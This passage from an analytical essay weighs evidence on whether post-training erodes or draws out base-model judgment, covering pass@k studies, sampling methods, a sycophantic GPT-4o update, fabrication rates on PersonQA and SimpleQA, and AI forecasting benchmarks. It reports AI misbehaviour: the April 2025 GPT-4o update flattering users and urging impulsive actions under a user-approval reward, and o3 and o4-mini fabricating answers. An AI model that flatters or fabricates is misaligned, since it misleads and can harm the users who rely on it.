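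Lake, Choi and Durrett also got chat-style answers out of a base model, but their prompt included the gist of the answer. URIAL is better evidence because it used the same prompt for every question. However, all these scores measure how good the answers look to a judge model. They don't show whether the base model was well calibrated, resisted pressure or gave sound advice.

### Applying a written standard

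*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to testing judgment. In the study, models used written criteria to assess texts in eight fields, including humor, creative writing, mathematical exposition and peer review. One criterion might be that a joke ends with a surprise. For each criterion, a model answered "yes" or "no" to whether each of 300 texts met it. The model's score was its agreement with the consensus of a panel of post-trained models, adjusted for how consistent its own answers were.

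As models became more capable, agreement reached a reference level on some criteria and was still rising on others. On 65 criteria, it leveled off below the reference. Many of these 65 concern identity and social groups, or qualities such as comic voice.

If the erosion view is right and post-training destroyed base models' feel for comic voice, base models should do better than their post-trained versions on this last group of criteria. Spangher and colleagues compared seven pairs of base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Both models in a pair received the same plain-text prompt, which included six worked examples of unrelated mechanical rules. The table shows the post-trained model's score minus the base model's, so a negative number means the base model did better.

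| Criteria on which agreement | Average of seven pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the reference | +0.036 | +0.108 | −0.013 |
| Is still rising | +0.034 | +0.123 | −0.011 |
| Levels off below it | +0.008 | +0.044 | −0.040 |

On average, the base models did no better than their post-trained versions on the criteria where agreement leveled off, and slightly worse on the others. The main exception is Qwen2.5 32B, whose base model did better in all three groups. This was the only pair to pass all three of the researchers' checks that the base model was working properly with the prompt, so the result deserves some weight. The smallest Qwen base model also did slightly better on the criteria where agreement was still rising.

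Because the panel consisted of post-trained models, a base model that judged well but differently would have lost points. In the same paper, GPT-5.6 agreed with the consensus less than the panel's strongest members did, even though it was more accurate on rules whose right answer a program could calculate.

Rules of that kind give a fairer comparison, because they don't depend on the consensus. Spangher and colleagues tested the base models on five of them, such as whether a text is shorter than the median. On nearly every rule, the base models were no better than their post-trained versions, and often worse, at separating texts that satisfied it from those that didn't. In the worst case, a base model's score was 61% of its post-trained version's. The one exception was Qwen2.5 14B on the length rule, where the base version scored 0.85 and the post-trained version scored 0.78.

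Prompting may explain some of this weakness. The base models almost always put nearly all their probability on "yes" or "no", but their answers varied enough to be usable on only 49% to 94% of the criteria, depending on the model. The researchers left the rest out of the comparison, which may make the base models look better than they were. Most pairs failed at least one check, so the researchers present the results as descriptive rather than as a hypothesis test. Even so, the study offers little support for the idea that models generally judged quality more finely before post-training.

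### Solving a problem once in many attempts

The best-known evidence that base models have hidden ability comes from mathematics and code. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) solved more problems than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, with 128 attempts, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RLVR version.

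As training progressed in one of the study's runs, the model's single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems it could solve in 256 attempts fell. RLVR had made the model more reliable on some problems it could already solve, but it could no longer solve others within 256 attempts.

A model can reach a correct answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On 24 of 25 grade-school math problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, it reasoned correctly at least once. The RLVR model did so on 23 of the 25 problems that it solved equally rarely. Most of the successes were therefore not luck, at least on easy problems. A program that passes all its tests is also unlikely to be a guess, but the "base" models in the coding experiments had already been instruction-tuned.

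The finding applies to RLVR, not to post-training in general. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tested. SFT on a stronger model's reasoning can therefore teach a model abilities it didn't have.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the view that RLVR mainly brings out existing ability. It examined 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model solved after reinforcement learning but not before, when it always chose its most probable next token. The base model solved all 29 at least once when the researchers sampled 64 answers per problem. But the paper also reports that longer training modestly improved real reasoning, on top of a much larger gain from better formatting.

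Whether RLVR can go further may depend on which problems the model practices on. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why the standard method tends to be limited to problems the base model can already solve. When every sampled answer is wrong, there is nothing to reward. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and training samples eight answers, the chance that at least one is correct is about 0.8%. A curriculum usually starts with easier problems and moves on to harder ones, so the model has some chance of success at each step. The paper argues that such training can teach a model to solve problems that the base model could not.

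Some base models also lack very simple reasoning skills, which post-training therefore can't erode or draw out. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters and gave them three people's birth years, followed by three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of those people. The models then had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. No model reliably did better than guessing among the three years, which would be right a third of the time, although the largest models of the standard Transformer design reached about 50% when the prompt contained no other text. Most of the models had trained on 1 trillion tokens, far fewer than the models people use, so larger base models may well have this skill.

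### Who picks the right answer

Solving a problem once in many attempts does not show good judgment, because someone still has to recognize the right answer. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 5% of the time. In 90 attempts, it has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.95⁹⁰) of giving at least one correct answer, but on average only four or five of the 90 answers will be correct. A user who picks one at random will get a correct answer 5% of the time, the same as if they had asked once.

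The user therefore needs a selector, which could be a person, a program or another model. The table shows how reliably it must reject wrong answers if it accepts 90% of right ones.

| Wrong answers the selector accepts | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
|---|---|
| 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 98% |

Even if a selector rejects nine wrong answers out of ten, two-thirds of the answers it accepts are still wrong. Mathematics and code often have nearly perfect selectors, such as an answer key or a set of tests. For a philosophical argument or a choice of strategy, telling the good answer from 85 plausible bad ones takes most of the judgment that the user wanted from the model. Yue and colleagues use pass@k to find the limits of what a model can solve, not to measure its practical usefulness.

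A vote among the answers requires no outside selector, but it works only when the errors are scattered. If the model in the example made the same mistake in 20% of its answers, that mistake would almost certainly win the vote.

RLVR uses a checker to select correct answers during training, so the model gets the answer right more often on the first attempt. This is an improvement for a user without a checker, even if the base model could already have found every answer.

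### Letting the base model choose

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses the base model's own probabilities to select answers. If p is the probability of a complete answer, the method aims to sample answers in proportion to p^α, with α greater than 1, which shifts probability toward answers that were already more likely.

Lowering the temperature is different because it sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a solution can begin in two ways. The model gives opening A a probability of 40%, and A leads to a single solution. It gives opening B 60%, but B leads to three solutions, each with an overall probability of 20%. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 0.6² = 0.36, so it favors B. Karan and Du's method squares the probabilities of whole solutions, which gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so it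 favors A.

A model can't list every possible answer, so the method approximates this by revising a draft. It picks a random point, has the model rewrite everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version. If the rewriting uses ordinary sampling, the probability of keeping the new version is (p(new)/p(old))^(α−1), capped at 1. With α = 4, the method always keeps a more probable version and has a 1/8 chance of keeping one that is half as probable. The method takes much more computation than writing one answer, but it needs no training or answer key.

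Karan and Du report that their sampling method nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics and did better on a coding test and on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests. They also report that it kept the variety of answers that reinforcement learning loses. The reinforcement learning had used mathematics problems, which gave their method an advantage on the coding test and AlpacaEval, and one of their three starting models had already gone through instruction tuning. Still, the results are good evidence that a base model's probabilities contain information about which reasoning is sound, and that ordinary sampling makes poor use of it.

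On contested questions, however, a base model's probabilities partly reflect what people usually write. Zhang and colleagues use a formula of the same form as p^α to explain how raters' preference for familiar text makes a model's answers less varied. If each of two views could be given in only one answer, with probabilities of 95% and 5%, α = 4 would reduce the second answer's probability to less than one in 100,000, however good the argument for it. Sharpening therefore helps when the right answer is the most probable one, which is more plausible for a mathematics problem than for a neglected moral argument.

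### When "latent" explains too much

The elicitation view is hard to refute if "latent" covers every answer a base model could produce, since the model gives almost any answer some probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even randomly sampled tokens would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, and they base their argument on practical numbers of attempts.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that the original hypothesis doesn't define "knowledge" or "capabilities", and that its supporters measure different things: how few training examples a model needs, how few of its parameters have to change, or what prompting alone can do. Critics such as Lambert take the hypothesis to mean that performance should level off after a little training, so they count continued improvement as evidence against it.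 A supporter can reply that the extra training brought out more of what the base model already had.

The paper proposes a definition based on algorithmic information theory, which usually measures a task's complexity by the length of the shortest program that performs it. The same idea helps separate strong claims of latent judgment from weak ones. Picking out an answer that appears in 5% of attempts takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits of information, and picking out a one-in-a-million answer takes about 20 bits. The selector has to supply this information again for every question, whereas a fixed prompt such as URIAL supplies its information only once. If a short prompt, written without knowing the answers, reliably brings out good judgment on new questions, the judgment was latent in a strong sense. If an expert has to pick the best of 100 attempts for each question, much of the judgment comes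 from the expert.

By this standard, there is good evidence that base models have the latent ability to answer in an assistant's style and give ordinary advice. There is also good evidence for some factual judgments. For example, several base models represented negated statements correctly but answered questions about them well only after post-training. The evidence is weaker for applying written criteria, where most base models did slightly worse than their post-trained versions even when given worked examples. Researchers have barely tested for latent ability on moral and strategic questions.

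Whether post-training erodes an ability also depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. Yue and colleagues found that RLVR improved models' ability to solve a problem in a single attempt but could reduce their ability to solve it at least once in 256 attempts. A critic who prefers the 256-attempt standard for philosophy would have to show both that the base model's rare good arguments disappear after post-training and that someone could have picked them out from the rest.

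## What deployed assistants show

Developers rarely release the base versions of leading commercial models, so outsiders can seldom compare a deployed assistant with the model it came from. Tests of deployed assistants show how good their judgment is, but not what they lost in post-training. These tests can still be evidence against the extreme view that post-training leaves no model with good judgment. They also show what can happen when a developer rewards the wrong thing.

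### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

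OpenAI trains each version of GPT-4o by supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses, then by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

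An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If the primary reward has a weight of 80% and user ratings 20%, the candid answer leads by 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14. With equal weights, the flattering answer leads by 0.10. Under the formula for the RLHF optimum with β = 10, a model that initially flattered half the time would flatter 20% of the time after training with the first weights and 73% with the second.

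OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations didn't catch the problem because none of them measured sycophancy. Their results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response. The user trial measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage. A model trained to please users should do well on those measures, so the trial had much the same weakness as the new reward.

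In its first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That change could help when users come to regret advice they liked at first, but users can also stay satisfied with bad advice.

The incident is good evidence that immediate approval is a risky training signal. It is much weaker evidence about post-training in general, because the earlier, more balanced version had also gone through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If OpenAI's explanation is right, one reward restrained sycophancy while another encouraged it, which fits the mixed effects of preference optimization in open models. The ratings plausibly played a role, but this is unproven because OpenAI did not publish measurements that separate their effect from that of the other changes.

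### Fabricated answers about people

The o3 and o1 figures that the August 2026 essay cites come from OpenAI's April 2025 system card (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI asked the models factual questions about people (PersonQA) and short factual questions on many subjects (SimpleQA). The last column is the remainder, presumably questions the model declined to answer.

| | Right | Fabricated | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
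| PersonQA: o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| PersonQA: o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| PersonQA: o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| SimpleQA: o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| SimpleQA: o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| SimpleQA: o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% |

OpenAI attributes o3's result to a tendency to make more claims, both right and wrong, but says the cause needs more research. The PersonQA figures fit this explanation. Per 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. It also got a smaller share of its attempted answers right, 64% compared with o1's 75%. o3 scores higher on ordinary accuracy, but o1 scores higher if a wrong answer loses more than about 0.7 times the points a right answer gains.

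One would expect this pattern if training had rewarded guessing. But OpenAI had trained both models with large-scale reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the change.

The figures are also dated, and not every later model continued the trend. GPT-5-mini, for example, often abstained on SimpleQA. But it is a small model, so its result doesn't show how current flagship models would do on PersonQA.

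### Forecasting against people

Forecasting tests a different part of judgment, because nobody knows the answer when the model gives its probability. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said that people were still ahead of AI systems and projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

The gap had already narrowed considerably by the end of Metaculus's spring tournament, which ran from January to April. Metaculus picked the ten best bots on one set of questions and compared them with ten professionals on 99 others, combining the forecasts within each team. The score for each question was 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. The bots averaged −1.25, compared with −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. If the professionals gave the actual outcome 50%, a score of −20.03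 would mean that the bots gave it about 41%, and a score of −1.25 would mean 49.4%.

The spring result is a statistical tie, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals could still have been somewhat better. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot in Metaculus's individual ranking.

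An AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on September 5, 2026. AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A system from the start-up Preseen had come third in the spring Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, an essay by a forecaster who works with Preseen, likens such tournaments to exhibition matches and calls them weaker evidence than a strict head-to-head comparison. It also reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on the institute's own benchmark.

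Trading profits are less informative. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that a founder of Preseen used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million on a prediction market in seven months. Profits depend on the size and timing of bets as well as accuracy, and journalists are more likely to hear about the winners.

### Forecasts with and without search

The bots in these tournaments could read the news. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested four Claude and two Qwen2.5 models without news access. They gave the models the wording of 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket and asked for a probability for each. They compared the models with a forecaster who always gives the base rate, the share of events in the set that happened. If 30% happened, this forecaster would earn a Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

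On questions resolved since June 30, 2025, the Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, only 11 to 15% less error than the base rate's 0.216. Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.210, too close to the base rate to tell apart, and the 7B version did worse, at 0.234. The base rate is a demanding comparison because a real forecaster wouldn't know it exactly in advance.

Li and colleagues say these questions came after the models' training data ended, but they list later cutoff dates for three of the four Claude models, so some answers may have been in those models' training data. The exception, Claude Opus 4.1, had the best score, so the small advantage over the base rate probably doesn't depend on leaked answers. Newer Claude versions did no better than older ones, but Anthropic has since released models newer than the latest in the study, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

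In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) tested newer models on 287 questions about events after July 1, 2026. Each model forecast once without search and once with access to archived news and web pages from before that date. The table gives Brier scores for five of the eight models, converted from the paper's scale. A forecaster who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

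| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.181 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.173 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.214 | 0.176 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.183 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.247 | 0.233 |

GPT-6 Astra improved on the constant forecast by 0.041 without search and by another 0.036 with it. Kimi K3 improved by 0.014 without search and by another 0.053 with it. The additional gain with search also depends on how well the model chooses what to read and interprets it. Models that read more pages generally gained more from search, and Claude Opus 5.5, which averaged less than one page per question, gained relatively little.

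Most of the gain from search did not come from pages that revealed outcomes. An old web page may contain newer text, but searching only the archive, which contained only pages captured before July 1, gave about four-fifths of the full improvement. On the 54 questions with a matching Polymarket contract, every model did worse than the market price when it could not search, and the best three did slightly better than the market when they could. That is too few questions to show that they can beat the market.

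Wang and colleagues also found that models sometimes weighed evidence badly. In one case, several models gave more weight to a launch date relayed on social media than to a newer official statement. On 76 of the 287 questions, the models did worse on average than a constant 50% forecast, both with and without search. A reasonable forecast can still be wrong, so this doesn't show bad judgment on all 76, but the records of the models' research do show some clear mistakes.

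None of these tests included a base model. The forecasting comparison that the August 2026 essay proposes would include one, and giving the base and post-trained versions the same archived pages would hold the evidence constant.

### Reasoning, scaffolding and aggregation

Metaculus tried to isolate the model's contribution by running 65 bots of its own, most of which differed only in the model they used. Each received a news summary and a prompt that asked for the status quo and a scenario for each outcome, and Metaculus combined five forecasts from each bot. GPT-5.1 came first with an average score of 11.3 in its high-reasoning setting, compared with 4.6 in its standard setting. All eight models that Metaculus compared at two levels of reasoning effort did better at the higher one.

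The bot using o3 came fourth out of the 65, even though o3 had fabricated a third of its answers about people. Recalling facts without help is evidently a different skill from weighing supplied news, so a high fabrication rate is a poor guide to how well a model forecasts.

The most successful entrants also use scaffolding, software that guides a model through research with prompts, tools and sometimes several agents. Metaculus's best simple bot placed 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but only 18th of 173 in spring 2026. In its survey of bot makers, Metaculus concludes that scaffolding matters much more once everyone uses frontier models. However, most of the leading entrants who answered the spring survey used GPT-5.4, which was newer than the models in Metaculus's bots, so the newer model may explain some of their lead over those bots.

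Combining forecasts helped less. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, and larger teams did worse. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Combining forecasts can't explain the bots' improvement since 2025 either, because the earlier score of −20.03 also came from a team.

Developers can also correct a system's probabilities using its past record. Neither Metaculus nor Wang and colleagues report how much this helps, but the expected calibration error (ECE) gives a rough idea. Suppose a group of forecasts averages 80% but only 70% of the events happen. Subtracting 10 percentage points from every forecast in the group lowers its Brier score by 0.1², or 0.01. If every group is corrected this way, the average reduction is at least the square of the ECE.

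Claude Opus 5.5 had an ECE of 0.110 with search, so perfectly correcting its calibration would lower its Brier score by at least 0.012, from 0.181 to 0.169. GPT-6 Astra had an ECE of 0.058, so its score would fall by at least 0.003, from 0.173 to 0.170. Differences in calibration may therefore explain most of the gap between the two models. In practice the gains would be smaller, because this calculation uses the outcomes, which a developer wouldn't have in advance.

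These estimates are hard to combine into one account of where forecasting skill comes from. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, cite an audit of 12 benchmark papers that found substantial gaps in reporting, including missing descriptions of scaffolding. The start-ups behind the strongest systems also add their own data and methods. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind these specialized systems, but doesn't explain where that figure comes from.

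AI systems that do well on ordinary forecasting questions may not do as well on the questions people ask when choosing a policy. These are often conditional, such as how a vaccine mandate would affect deaths compared with no mandate. According to the same essay, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, and its experts still thought top human forecasters were better at them.

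Long-range forecasts are harder to check. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a system from the start-up FutureSearch gives a 7% chance that the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040. Its reasons are the number of viruses, slow vaccine development and the difficulty of getting people to use preventive treatments. Readers can assess those reasons now, but they can't tell from them whether 7% is a better estimate than 2% or 20%.
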